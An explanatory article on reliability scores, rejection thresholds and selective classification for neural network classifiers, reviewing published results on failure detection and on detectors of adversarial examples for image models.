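# Reliability scores and decision validation for neural network classifiers, and why detecting adversarial inputs has not made them robust

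## What is a reliability score, and how can it be used to accept or reject a decision?

A neural network classifier assigns each input one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck" for a photograph, or "malware" or "harmless" for a file. All classifiers make mistakes, and a system's overall accuracy doesn't show which decisions are wrong. A reliability score is a number that the system computes for its decision on one input, and it should be higher when that decision is more likely to be right. If the score falls below a threshold, the system withholds the decision, which is called rejection or abstention. Detavernier and De Bock (2025), in *Robustness and uncertainty*, give the example of a patient, who cares less about a model's average performance than about whether to rely on its prediction this time. If the prediction looks unreliable, a doctor can give a second opinion or order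 more tests.

Researchers have tried the same arrangement as a defence against adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that the classifier mislabels them. A detector is a rule or model that rejects inputs it flags as adversarial. Reliability scores and detectors are both forms of decision validation, which is any check made after the classifier has chosen a label to decide whether to accept it.

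### From input to label

An image reaches the network as a long list of pixel values. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by learned weights, adds further learned numbers and passes the result on. The last layer produces one number per label, the logit. Logits can be of any size, so a final step, the softmax function, turns them into positive numbers that add up to one. For logits z₁ to zₖ, the softmax probability of label i is

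pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(zₖ)).

Suppose the labels are "cat", "dog" and "fox" and the logits are 4, 2 and 1. The softmax probabilities are about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04, so the classifier outputs "cat", the label with the highest probability. Although these numbers are called probabilities, the formula doesn't ensure that they match how often the network is right. Labels with a softmax probability of 0.84 may be correct 84% of the time, or 60%.

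### Where to put the threshold

The simplest reliability score is the highest softmax probability, 0.84 in the example, so "cat" is accepted at a threshold of 0.8 but rejected at 0.9. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, describe the general scheme as a classifier paired with a selection function, which accepts an input if its score reaches the threshold and otherwise returns "don't know". Their method starts from a trained network and adds only the selection function.

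C. K. Chow derived the best possible rejection rule in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970). Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues (2020) state it in modern form in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification*. They assign a loss of 1 to an error, 0 to a correct label, and c to a rejection, where c is between 0 and 0.5. Let p be the probability that the most likely label is right. Accepting that label has an expected loss of 1 − p and rejecting it has a loss of c, so the system should reject when p is below 1 − c. If c is 0.2, for example, the system should reject a label when p is below 0.8, and accept it whether p is 0.88 or 0.96.

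The rule assumes that p is the true probability of the label given the input, which is unknown in practice. A network provides only an estimate, and Charoenphakdee and colleagues note that accurate estimates can be hard to get from deep networks. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule is no longer optimal when the estimates contain errors.

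The cost c can also be hard to set, as in Geifman and El-Yaniv's example of an autopilot that disengages itself. They instead fix a tolerable error rate and accept as many inputs as that rate allows, which *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) calls the bounded-improvement model. The model uses coverage, which is the share of inputs on which the system accepts a decision, and selective risk, which is the error rate among the accepted decisions.

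Geifman and El-Yaniv used about 5,000 labelled images to choose the threshold for a network with roughly 93.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. With a target of 1% error, the system accepted 78.6% of separate test images and misclassified 0.92% of those. With a target of 5%, it accepted 96%. The method guarantees the target with a probability the user sets (99.9% here), provided that future inputs come from the same distribution as the images used to set the threshold, a condition that an attacker's inputs need not meet.

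### A worked example

Suppose a classifier gets 80 of 1,000 inputs wrong, an error rate of 8%. The system rejects the 100 decisions with the lowest reliability scores, which include 50 of the errors. It accepts the other 900, so coverage is 90%. Of those 900 decisions, 30 are wrong, so selective risk is 30/900, or 3.3%.

The other 50 rejected decisions were correct. Chow's costs show when rejection is still worthwhile. Without rejection, the errors cost 80 in total. With rejection, the total cost is 30 for the remaining errors plus 100c for the 100 rejected decisions. This comes to 50 when c = 0.2, a clear improvement, but 80 when c = 0.5, the same as without rejection.

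Rejecting 100 inputs at random would remove about 8 errors and leave selective risk at 8%, compared with 3.3% in the example. A perfect score would rank all 80 errors lowest, so rejecting those 80 inputs would reduce selective risk to zero at 92% coverage. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, measure how far a real system falls short of this perfect ordering at each level of coverage. In the example, the shortfall at 90% coverage is 3.3 percentage points.

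### Why a decision may be wrong

The 80 errors may have different causes. Some are mistakes on inputs similar to those in the training data. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) list missing evidence in the image and a poorly fitted model among the reasons for such mistakes in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*. A better model removes some of these errors but not others. For example, two patients with identical records may have different illnesses, and a classifier that uses only the records cannot be right about both.

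Other errors come from unfamiliar inputs. Jaeger and colleagues imagine a classifier that has learned to tell apes from bears. It may be given an ape of a breed absent from the training images, for which "ape" is still correct, or a meerkat or a photograph of a house number, for which none of its labels is correct. The classifier may well label the new breed correctly, in which case a system that rejects the image for being unusual discards a correct decision. Jaeger and colleagues therefore object to tests that rate a score by how well it spots unusual inputs without checking whether the classifier got them wrong.

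An attacker can also manipulate an input, choosing a change because it makes the classifier err. The attacker can look for inputs on which the reliability score fails as well, whereas blurred photographs and images from new hospital scanners arise without regard to the score.

### Calibration, ranking and resistance to manipulation

People want different properties from a reliability score, often without saying which. A score is calibrated if its values can be read as probabilities, so that 80% of decisions with a score of 0.8 are correct. It ranks correctly if correct decisions get higher scores than wrong ones, regardless of the exact values. It resists manipulation if an attacker who can make small changes to the input cannot raise the score of a wrong decision above the acceptance threshold.

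A calibrated score does not necessarily rank right decisions above wrong ones. If each of the 1,000 decisions above gets a score of 0.92, the score is perfectly calibrated, because 920 of them are right. It is still useless for rejection, because no threshold separates any decision from any other. A score can also rank decisions perfectly and be badly calibrated. This happens if all 920 right decisions score higher than all 80 wrong ones, but every score lies between 0.98 and 1. As probabilities, these scores are far too high for the wrong decisions, yet a threshold between the two groups rejects exactly those 80.

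A common fix for overconfident networks is to rescale their scores after training. Rabanser and Papernot point out that a rescaling that preserves the order of the scores also preserves the set of accepted inputs at any given coverage, so selective risk does not change. (Temperature scaling, which divides all logits by one constant before the softmax, can reorder inputs slightly, but they find that the benefit is small.) Confidence values can even become calibrated while right and wrong decisions become harder to tell apart. *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* (2024) reports this for label smoothing, a training method that moves a little of the target probability from the correct label to the others.

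Which property a system needs depends on how it sets the threshold. Jaeger and colleagues argue that ranking is enough if an engineer picks the threshold using labelled validation data, for instance to reject 20% of cases. Chow's rule treats the score as a probability, so it requires more than ranking, and more than calibration on average. With c = 0.1, it would accept all the decisions scored 0.92, including the 80 errors.

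Neither property is much evidence of resistance to manipulation. Both are averages over inputs that occur in ordinary use, whereas an attacker needs only one bad input close to a given image. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) illustrate the difference in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* with a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random tests have less than a 0.1% chance of revealing a failure, so the system looks the same as one that never fails. An attacker, however, does not choose inputs at random. Resistance alone is also of little use, because a score of zero for every input would reject all the right decisions as well as the wrong ones.

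### Adversarial examples and the basic gradient attack

Carlini and colleagues call an altered input x′ adversarial if it lies within a distance ε of the natural input x and the classifier gets it wrong. The meaning of ε, the perturbation budget, depends on how distance is measured. Under the L∞ distance, ε caps the change to any single pixel value. Under L2, it caps the Euclidean length of the whole change, so a large alteration of a few pixels can count as much as a faint one spread over the image. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, an L∞ budget of 4/255 lets each value move by at most four of the 255 brightness steps, which people hardly notice. Carlini and colleagues concede that real attackers need not keep to such limits, but defend them as a well-defined first test, since a system that fails against small changes will almost certainly fail against less restricted ones.

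Finding an adversarial example is an optimisation problem. During training, an algorithm adjusts the network's weights to lower the loss, a number that is large when the network gives the correct label a low probability. The attacker leaves the weights alone and adjusts the image to raise the loss. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made projected gradient descent the standard way of doing this. In the simplest form, which Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025) set out in *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, the attack starts with a change δ of zero and repeats these steps:

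1. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the image x + δ. It gives, for every pixel value, the direction in which a small change raises the loss.
2. Move every pixel value by a fixed amount α in that direction.
3. Project δ back into the budget. Under L∞ this means cutting any change larger than ε back to ε.

Each step replaces δ with P(δ + α · sign(∇L)), where P is the projection, α is the step size, L is the loss and ∇L is its gradient. The attack increases the loss, and is called "descent" because it decreases the negative loss. Doldo and colleagues ran it on an ordinary ResNet50, a widely used image network, trained on the large ImageNet photograph collection. With ε = 4/255 and α = ε/4, the attack needed a median of three steps to change the label.

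A failed attack is weaker evidence than a successful one. Checking every permitted change to an image takes too much computation, so researchers estimate robust accuracy by running the strongest attack they have. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a classifier labels correctly under every change within the budget. The estimate is an upper bound, because a stronger attack may find errors that the first one missed.

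The attack can also raise reliability scores. Doldo and colleagues note that the usual loss is greatest when the network gives a wrong label with maximal confidence. An attacker who keeps increasing the loss after the label has changed therefore pushes up the highest softmax probability. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, used an attack that controls this confidence by setting the margin by which the wrong label's logit must exceed all others. A threshold of 0.8 on the highest softmax probability may reject an unaltered but blurred image of a cat and accept a manipulated one.

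### The appeal of detection, and two kinds of attack

By 2017 researchers had proposed many ways to make classifiers label adversarial examples correctly, but Carlini and Wagner judged that none had worked. Researchers turned to detecting such inputs instead. Many detectors can be added to a trained classifier without retraining it or reducing its accuracy on the ordinary inputs that the detector accepts. Detection also looks easier than correct labelling, because a detector only has to decide whether something is wrong with an input, while a classifier may have to choose among a thousand labels. Similarly, a reader can see that a word is misspelt without knowing which word the writer meant.

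Tramèr (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, reports that researchers largely considered detection easier than classification. The usual measure of success is consistent with this view. A system with a reject option passes on an input if it labels the clean version correctly and, for each altered version within the budget, either labels it correctly or rejects it. Any classifier that is robust without rejection also passes this test, so a reject option can only make the test easier to pass, though this does not show by how much.

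A detector's effectiveness depends on what the attack targets. A fixed attack, such as the gradient attack above, targets only the classifier, while an adaptive attack targets the whole defence, including the detector. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one constructed after the defence is completely specified, using knowledge of that defence and bound only by the stated limits on the attacker. A white-box attacker knows the model, its parameters and the detector.

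Carlini and colleagues hold that a defence should assume the attacker knows its design. They cite Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, under which a system may rely on a secret key that its owner can replace, but never on the secrecy of its design. They consider tests against fixed attacks to be of very limited use. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues called adaptive attacks the de facto standard for evaluating defences. When the detector's score has a usable gradient, the attacker can adapt the basic attack by adding to the loss a term that grows as the score moves toward acceptance, then maximising the sum by gradient ascent.

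## How well do reliability scores find ordinary mistakes?

Most research on reliability scores assumes that nobody is trying to fool them. The inputs are ordinary photographs, patient records or product reviews, and a score works if it ranks the classifier's mistakes near the bottom. Some scores need only the logits of one network, while others need extra models or stored training examples.

### Scores from one network's logits

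Hendrycks and Gimpel tested the highest softmax probability in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2017), and researchers still measure new scores against it. One known weakness is overconfidence. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017), Guo, Pleiss and colleagues reported that modern networks tend to give probabilities higher than their actual accuracy. They recommended temperature scaling. With T as the constant that divides the logits, the softmax formula becomes

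pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / (exp(z₁/T) + … + exp(zₖ/T)).

An engineer picks the T that makes the correct labels of a validation set as probable as possible. A value above 1 moves the probabilities closer together, which lowers the highest one but never changes which label is most probable.

Other scores use the logits directly, without the softmax. The energy score is log(exp(z₁) + … + exp(zₖ)), with the sign chosen here so that higher means more reliable. Liu, Wang and colleagues introduced it in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (2020) to detect unfamiliar inputs, for which a network's logits are often small overall. The logit gap is the largest logit minus the second largest. The table compares these scores on the earlier cat example, with logits 4, 2 and 1, and on an image with logits 9, 9 and 1.

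| Score | Logits 4, 2, 1 | Logits 9, 9, 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Highest softmax probability | 0.84 | 0.50 |
| The same with T = 2 | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| Logit gap | 2 | 0 |
| Energy score | 4.17 | 9.69 |

For the image with logits 9, 9 and 1, two labels are tied for first place, so the softmax probability and the logit gap are both low. But the energy score is more than twice as high as for the cat, because it depends on the overall size of the logits and hardly at all on how far the first label leads. It is therefore probably a poor choice for catching a classifier's ordinary confusions, even if it works well on unfamiliar inputs.

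### Scores that need extra models or stored examples

A network may be confident for accidental reasons, such as which examples it was trained on. One remedy is an ensemble, a group of networks trained separately for the same task, because its members often disagree where the training data did not determine the answer. *Robustness Quantification and Uncertainty Quantification* (Detavernier and De Bock, 2026) gives the usual formula for this disagreement, which uses entropy, a measure of how evenly a distribution spreads its probability over the labels. Entropy is 0 when one label has all the probability and 1 bit when two labels split it evenly.

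disagreement = entropy of the members' average prediction − average entropy of the members' predictions

Suppose one member gives "cat" 0.9 and "dog" 0.1, and another gives the reverse. Their average is an even split, which has an entropy of 1 bit, but each member's entropy is 0.47 bits. The disagreement is the difference, 0.53 bits. If both members give an even split, the disagreement is zero, even though each gives both classes the same probability. Researchers use disagreement to estimate epistemic uncertainty, which is uncertainty that more data or a better model could remove. Uncertainty is called aleatoric if it would remain even with a perfect model, as with the two identical patient records.

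An ensemble requires training several networks, while Monte Carlo dropout is a substitute that needs only one. It runs that network many times on the same input, each time with some of its units switched off at random, and averages the outputs.

Jiang, Kim and colleagues left the network's probabilities aside in *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier* (2018) and compared each input with the training data instead. Their trust score is

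distance to the nearest class other than the predicted one / distance to the predicted class,

where the distance to a class is the distance to its closest training example, after the removal of outliers. If the closest cat is at distance 3 and the closest example of any other class is at distance 6, the decision "cat" has a trust score of 2. A score below 1 means that the input lies closer to some other class than to the one the network chose. The method depends on distances that reflect real similarity, and Heng and Soh (2025), in *Know When to Abstain*, note that it has proved ineffective on high-dimensional images.

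*Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence* (2019), by Corbière, Thome and colleagues, introduces ConfidNet, a second network that learns to predict the probability the classifier gives to the correct label. If the image classified as a cat with a softmax probability of 0.84 is really a dog, the correct label's probability is only 0.11. This probability would make an excellent score, since any decision for which it exceeds 0.5 must be right. But calculating it requires the correct label, which is known only during training, so ConfidNet estimates it from the classifier's internal features. A classifier with almost perfect accuracy on its training images makes few mistakes for ConfidNet to learn from.

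### Turning a score into a guarantee

Geifman and El-Yaniv's method for choosing a threshold works with any of these scores. It needs a calibration set of labelled inputs that played no part in training. Let R be the selective risk on future inputs, r* the highest error rate the user will tolerate, and δ the tolerated chance that the method fails. When the method finds a suitable threshold, it guarantees that

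Pr(R > r*) < δ,

where the probability concerns the random draw of the calibration set.

The argument is a matter of counting. Suppose that at some threshold the system accepts m calibration inputs and gets k of them wrong. The observed error rate k/m may be low by luck, so the method calculates how high the true rate could plausibly be. It finds the rate b at which k or fewer errors would occur with probability exactly δ:

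Σ (from j = 0 to k) C(m, j) bʲ (1 − b)ᵐ⁻ʲ = δ.

With 10 errors among 1,000 accepted images and δ = 0.001, the observed error rate is 1% but the bound b is about 2.4%. A user who wants at most 2% error needs a stricter threshold. The method searches for one by repeatedly halving the range of candidates, and it divides δ by the number of steps because each step adds another chance that the bound is wrong.

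This guarantee holds even when the score is poor, but a poor score lowers coverage, and in the worst case no threshold meets the target. The guarantee does depend on the same-distribution condition, so errors counted among one hospital's patients don't limit the error rate among another's. Conformal prediction, which outputs a set of labels instead of one, relies on a similar assumption.

The bound also covers all errors together, although a missed illness and a false alarm may matter very differently. For two-class problems, *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions* (2026) considers a separate limit for each type of error among the accepted decisions. It proves that, given the true class probabilities, one can replace any abstaining rule with another that abstains only in a middle range of probability, without changing coverage or raising either error rate.

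### The softmax baseline under one protocol

For years, separate research communities tested their scores on separate tasks. Jaeger and colleagues tested scores from four of these communities on the same tasks, using six image collections that included CIFAR-10, wildlife photographs from camera traps and microscope slides of tissue. They used small convolutional networks, a long-established design for images, and ImageNet-pretrained vision transformers, a newer design. The tests included ordinary test images, corrupted images, unfamiliar varieties of known classes and new classes.

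The main measure is the selective risk averaged over all levels of coverage. On CIFAR-10, a convolutional network misclassified 5.65% of the test images. Rejecting images at random would give an average selective risk of 5.65% too, and a perfect ordering would reduce it to about 0.16%. Ordering the images by their highest softmax probability reduced it to 0.56%, more than nine tenths of the possible improvement.

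More elaborate scores rarely did better. With convolutional networks on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the average selective risk was 7.0% for the plain softmax score, 6.7% for softmax probabilities averaged over 50 dropout runs and 7.3% for ConfidNet. On the camera-trap photographs the figures were 6.2%, 5.3% and 14.3%. One exception was ordinary tissue slides, where ConfidNet reached 0.50%, against 1.01% for the plain softmax score and 0.69% with dropout. But Jaeger and colleagues found no method from the literature that beat the softmax baseline across the whole range of conditions. Their main comparison left out the energy score, the trust score and ensembles of separately trained networks, so the finding doesn't extend to those.

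Part of ConfidNet's earlier success came from the choice of measure. Its inventors had reported that it separated right from wrong decisions better than the dropout average did, and Jaeger and colleagues reproduced that result. But dropout also made the classifier more accurate, and a measure of ranking alone doesn't reflect that improvement. Average selective risk reflects both ranking and accuracy, and by that measure the dropout average did better on both CIFAR datasets.

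Rounding has also made the softmax baseline look worse than it is. Computers usually store softmax probabilities with 32 bits, and at that precision a probability very close to 1 rounds to exactly 1, so all decisions with that value tie. For a vision transformer on CIFAR-10, the chance that a correct decision outranked a wrong one was 85.9% with 32 bits and 94.9% with 64. A new score can seem to beat the baseline by nine percentage points just by avoiding the rounding.

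Every score did worse under unfamiliar conditions. With convolutional networks, the softmax score's average selective risk on tissue slides rose from 1.0% to 14.3% when the slides came from a hospital absent from the training data. With vision transformers, it rose from less than 0.01% to 6.3%. Some of that increase comes from a less accurate classifier and some from a worse ranking, but both would affect a user who had calibrated a threshold at the first hospital. Scores designed to spot unfamiliar inputs did better than the others only when the images belonged to new classes, and often only slightly. When CIFAR-10 networks received photographs of house numbers, the average selective risk was 42.1% for the largest logit and 42.9% for the softmax score.

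The trials also cast doubt on whether the distinction between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty is useful in practice. Measures of epistemic uncertainty should have had an advantage on unfamiliar images, but Jaeger and colleagues did not find one.

### Likelihood ratios and the logit gap

Heng and Soh approached the problem from statistics, by asking what the best possible score would be. They treat "this decision is right" and "this decision is wrong" as competing hypotheses. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical theorem about such choices, then implies that the best score is a likelihood ratio:

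s(x) = p(x | right) / p(x | wrong).

Here p(x | right) is the density of inputs like x among those the classifier gets right, and p(x | wrong) is the density among those it gets wrong. No other score accepts fewer wrong decisions than the ratio p(x | right) / p(x | wrong) while rejecting the same share of right ones. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a decision is right equal this ratio times a constant, so the ratio ranks inputs in the same order as the true probability of being right, which is the quantity in Chow's rule. The lemma confirms that this probability is the right target, but estimating it is still difficult.

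Heng and Soh prove that the highest softmax probability meets the target if it equals the true chance of being right for every single input, which is far more than calibration on average. The logit gap meets it too if, in addition, nearly all the remaining probability belongs to the second label. For cases where the probabilities can't be trusted, they propose scores that divide the training examples into those the classifier gets right and those it gets wrong. One of these, which they call Δ-KNN, is

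average log-distance to the k nearest wrongly classified examples − average log-distance to the k nearest correctly classified examples.

The distances are between the network's internal features, and k is typically 25 to 50. Inputs that resemble past successes more than past mistakes get high scores.

They tested these scores on EVA, a highly accurate image classifier, and on a version of CLIP, a model that matches images to written labels. The test images included ordinary ImageNet photographs, sketches and corrupted photographs. They also tested a small language model on Amazon reviews. The table gives the average selective risk in per cent; lower is better.

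| Score | EVA, 4 image sets | CLIP, 7 image sets | Reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy score | 9.89 | 21.5 | 12.9 |
| Highest softmax probability | 5.43 | 8.43 | 12.2 |
| Distance to nearest training examples | 5.56 | 9.83 | 19.4 |
| Δ-KNN | 4.31 | 5.89 | 12.4 |
| Logit gap | 4.11 | 5.67 | 12.4 |
| Δ-KNN and logit gap combined | 4.00 | 5.01 | 12.0 |

Separating past successes from past mistakes clearly improved on plain distance to the training data. On images, however, most of the gain over the softmax baseline came from the logit gap, which needs only the classifier's own outputs. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, the logit gap cut CLIP's average risk from 9.08% to 4.83%, and adding Δ-KNN lowered it to 3.98%. Δ-KNN needs labelled examples, and with only 0.1% of them, roughly one image per class, the combination's risk was 4.81%, practically the same as with the gap alone. With CLIP, the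 energy score was worse on average than rejecting inputs at random.

These results are consistent with the trials by Jaeger and colleagues, which left the logit gap out of their main comparison and used far fewer labels than ImageNet's thousand. The number of labels probably matters. With two labels, the softmax probability and the logit gap put inputs in the same order, but with a thousand, many small probabilities can pull the highest one down even when the top label is well ahead of every rival. On the reviews, which have only five possible ratings, the softmax probability was slightly better than the gap. The best combination reached 11.9%, against 12.2% for softmax alone, so the advantage of the new scores largely disappears outside images.

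### Altering the model instead of estimating its errors

Uncertainty scores estimate how likely the model is to be wrong. This is hardest when the estimate is most needed, because the size of the error depends on how the training data differ from inputs nobody has yet labelled. Detavernier and De Bock (2025), in *Robustness quantification*, instead score a decision by how far the model could change before the label changed, regardless of the model's actual accuracy. "Robustness" here refers to changes in the model while the input stays fixed, unlike robustness to adversarial examples.

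Their method applies to generative classifiers, which assign a probability P(c, f) to each combination of a label c and a set of features f. To alter the model, they replace P with the mixture (1 − ε)P + εQ, where Q may be any distribution at all. The score is the smallest ε for which some Q overturns the label. The most damaging Q puts all its probability on the second most likely label together with exactly the features observed. If Δ is the difference between the two leading labels' joint probabilities, the tie occurs when (1 − ε)Δ = ε, which gives

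robustness = Δ / (1 + Δ).

This can reverse the ranking that confidence would give. For example, a model might choose between two diagnoses for each of two patients. It gives the first patient's record a probability of 0.2 and the diagnoses 60% and 40%, so Δ is 0.04. It gives the second patient's record a probability of 0.01 and the diagnoses 90% and 10%, so Δ is 0.008. A confidence score ranks the second decision higher, but the robustness score ranks it lower because the record is rare and a small change to the model would be enough to overturn the diagnosis. Detavernier and De Bock also use a local version, which alters each component of the model separately and keeps the model's structure intact.

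They first tested both versions on artificial data, using naive Bayes classifiers, which treat the features as independent once the class is known. The training sets had 25 to 100 examples, some from a different distribution than the test data. As the sets shrank and the mismatch grew, the uncertainty scores became much worse at identifying correct decisions, while the robustness scores held up better and varied less between training sets.

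Results on real data were more mixed. Detavernier and De Bock compared six uncertainty scores with the two robustness scores on 14 tabular datasets, such as credit applications and medical records. Local robustness gave the best ranking on 6 of the 14 for naive Bayes and on 7 for generative forests, a probabilistic relative of random forests. When they cut the naive Bayes training sets to 50 examples and corrupted a fifth of the feature values, local robustness was best on 9. In that harder setting, on a dataset of Portuguese students' exam results, accuracy averaged over all rejection rates was about 90% for either robustness score and 86% for the best uncertainty score. In other comparisons, the differences were often a fraction of a percentage point, on test sets of about 60 to 1,200 cases.

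The two approaches fail on partly different inputs, so it makes sense to combine them. Detavernier and De Bock ranked the inputs by each score and averaged each input's two ranks, using weights learned from the training data. On breast cancer records, rejecting 10% of cases by the combined ranking left fewer than half as many errors as rejecting 10% by uncertainty alone. But the test set had only about 270 patients, so the difference was only a few decisions.

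The broader comparison suggests that combining the scores helps modestly. Detavernier and De Bock write that the combination does best in most cases, but their count appears to include ties, in which the learned weights selected just one of the two scores. For naive Bayes, combining uncertainty with global robustness did strictly better than either score alone on 8 of the 14 collections, and combining it with local robustness did so on 4. For generative forests, the counts were 1 and 2. The learned weights could also be wrong. On the Portuguese students' results, this time without the added corruption, they relied entirely on uncertainty, although local robustness alone did better.

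Detavernier and De Bock (2026), in *Local Robustness Quantification for Naive Bayes Classifiers and Generative Forests*, tried two further ways of altering the model on 11 datasets. The best robustness and uncertainty scores were within 0.3 percentage points of each other in average accuracy, and they declined to call either kind better. They stress that robustness has a practical advantage because it needs no retraining, while an ensemble does.

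None of these experiments used neural networks, which normally provide only the probability of a label given the input, not joint probabilities. In *Robustness Quantification for Discriminative Models*, Lassance and De Bock (2026) removed the need for joint probabilities by measuring changes to the model through odds. The resulting robustness score is the highest class probability divided by the second highest. They tested it on tree-based models, and accuracy rose as they rejected the least robust decisions.

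For a softmax network, that ratio is exp(z₁ − z₂), where z₁ and z₂ are the two largest logits. It therefore ranks inputs exactly as the logit gap does, so the image results of Heng and Soh are evidence for it too. Lassance and De Bock warn that the ratio can favour overconfident decisions and advise calibrating the model first. However, temperature scaling would not change the ranking, because it divides every gap by the same T.

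### The same threshold on manipulated images

All these comparisons support using a score to rank ordinary mistakes, but nobody chose their inputs with the score in mind. Bhushan, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Variational Encoder-Based Reliable Classification*, applied one softmax threshold to ordinary, noisy and attacked versions of the same images. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the system accepted 91% of the unaltered images and classified 99.8% of those correctly. When they added random noise of up to 0.1 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, rejection worked as intended. The system accepted only 72% of the images but still classified 97% of those correctly.

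They then ran a fixed, repeated gradient attack with a budget of 0.2. The system still accepted 60% of the images, but only 5.4% of the accepted labels were correct. On traffic signs it accepted 85% of the attacked images, compared with 61% of the unaltered ones, and almost every accepted label was wrong.

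## How do detectors try to recognise adversarial inputs?

An attack can give a wrong label a high softmax probability, so a detector has to measure something other than confidence. Between 2017 and 2020, researchers proposed many warning signs to look for, such as an unusual position in the network's feature space or a label that changes when faint noise is added. Most of the results below come from the detectors' inventors, who tested them against fixed attacks. Attacks designed to evade these detectors later defeated most of them, and Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten detectors in 2017.

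Researchers test detectors against a few standard attacks. The fast gradient method changes every pixel once, by ε, in the direction that raises the loss. The iterative method takes several smaller steps of the same kind, much like projected gradient descent. DeepFool treats the boundaries between classes as flat and steps across the nearest one. The saliency-map attack makes large changes to a few pixels. The Carlini–Wagner attack searches for the smallest change that makes the wrong label's score exceed every other label's by a chosen margin.

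### Networks trained on adversarial examples

The most direct approach is to collect adversarial examples and train a network to recognise them. In *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*, Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017) argued that this must be possible, because a classifier would label adversarial examples correctly if they followed the distribution it had learned. They used a statistical test to compare batches of inputs with the training data. On MNIST, the test found a difference in all 200 trials with batches of 50 fast-gradient images. For an attack on decision trees that changed about one pixel per image, even batches of 500 were too small.

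A batch test cannot identify which inputs are adversarial, so Grosse and colleagues also added an eleventh class, "outlier", to the ten digits. They trained a network, attacked it, and trained a new one on a mixture of two thirds ordinary images and one third adversarial images, with only the adversarial images labelled "outlier". The system needs no threshold, because it rejects an input whenever "outlier" is the top label. It rejected 0.5% of ordinary digits, 99.9% of adversarial images from the fast-gradient attack with ε = 0.3, and 84% of those from the saliency-map attack.

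These rates depended on which attack the network was trained on. A network trained on saliency-map images also rejected about 97% of fast-gradient images at ε = 0.275, but one trained on fast-gradient images rejected fewer than 10% of saliency-map images and mislabelled the rest.

Gong, Wang and Ku (2017), in *Adversarial and Clean Data Are Not Twins*, left the classifier alone and trained a separate two-class network on the images themselves. Its accuracy exceeded 99% on three image collections. They then varied the size of the change on CIFAR-10, with a detector trained at ε = 0.03:

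| ε of the attack | Share of adversarial images detected |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 100% |
| 0.1 | 100% |
| 0.03 | 99.97% |
| 0.01 | 0.3% |

The detector had apparently learned to recognise changes above a certain size, so it missed almost all of the fainter ones.

Metzen, Genewein and colleagues (2017), in *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations*, attached a small detector network to a middle layer of the classifier, so it received the classifier's internal features instead of pixels. They froze the classifier and trained the detector on 45,000 CIFAR-10 images and an adversarial version of each. The detector outputs a number between 0 and 1, which they interpret as the probability that the input is adversarial. They tested it on equal numbers of ordinary and adversarial images, so guessing would be right half the time. The detector was more than 80% accurate against every attack that reduced the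 classifier's accuracy to below 30%, and more than 90% accurate against those that reduced it to below 10%.

On ten classes of ImageNet photographs, detection accuracy was at least 85% for every attack but one. The exception was an iterative attack with a small L2 budget, on which the detector trained against it did no better than guessing. A detector trained on the same attack with three times the budget recognised the weaker version with 78% accuracy, so the weak attack did leave a detectable pattern, which the detector trained on it had not learned to recognise.

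Metzen and colleagues concluded that the attacks they tested change inputs in regular ways that a network can learn to recognise. They suggested that an attacker might make detection harder by adding randomness. They also built an attack that targets the classifier and detector together, and for some settings it reduced the original detector's performance to near chance.

### Density and distance in feature space

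A detector trained on examples of attacks may learn features specific to those attacks. In *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017) started instead from the structure of natural images. Most possible grids of pixels look like static, and researchers often picture natural images as a thin, curved surface, or manifold, within the space of all grids. Feinman and colleagues assumed that a change that fools the network without altering what the picture shows pushes the image off this surface, although some altered images may still lie very close to it.

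They measured closeness in the classifier's last hidden layer, where they expected the surface to have a simpler shape than in pixel space. If φ(x) is the list of numbers that this layer produces for input x, the kernel density score is

K(x) = Σ exp(−‖φ(x) − φ(xᵢ)‖² / σ²),

where the sum runs over the training examples xᵢ of the predicted class. The bandwidth σ sets how quickly an example's influence fades. A training example at distance σ adds 0.37 to the score, and one at distance 3σ adds about 0.0001. A manipulated cat that the network labels "dog" should therefore score low, because few training dogs are near it.

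An adversarial example close to the wrong class can still have a high density, so Feinman and colleagues added a second score, uncertainty, measured as the variance of the predictions over 50 dropout runs. On CIFAR-10, the Carlini–Wagner attack raised the uncertainty for 93% of images and lowered the density for 92%. The iterative attack, when continued long after the label had changed, pushed images deep into the wrong class. It therefore raised the uncertainty for only 4% of images but lowered the density for 99%.

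Feinman and colleagues combined the two scores using logistic regression, a simple method that learns a weight for each, and trained it on examples of the attacks. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a detector ranks a random adversarial input as more suspicious than a random ordinary one, which is 50% for guessing. The AUC over all attacks was 92.6% on MNIST, 85.5% on CIFAR-10 and 90.2% on SVHN, a collection of house-number images. The ordinary inputs included images with random noise as large as the attacks' changes, so a detector that only reacted to noise would have done badly.

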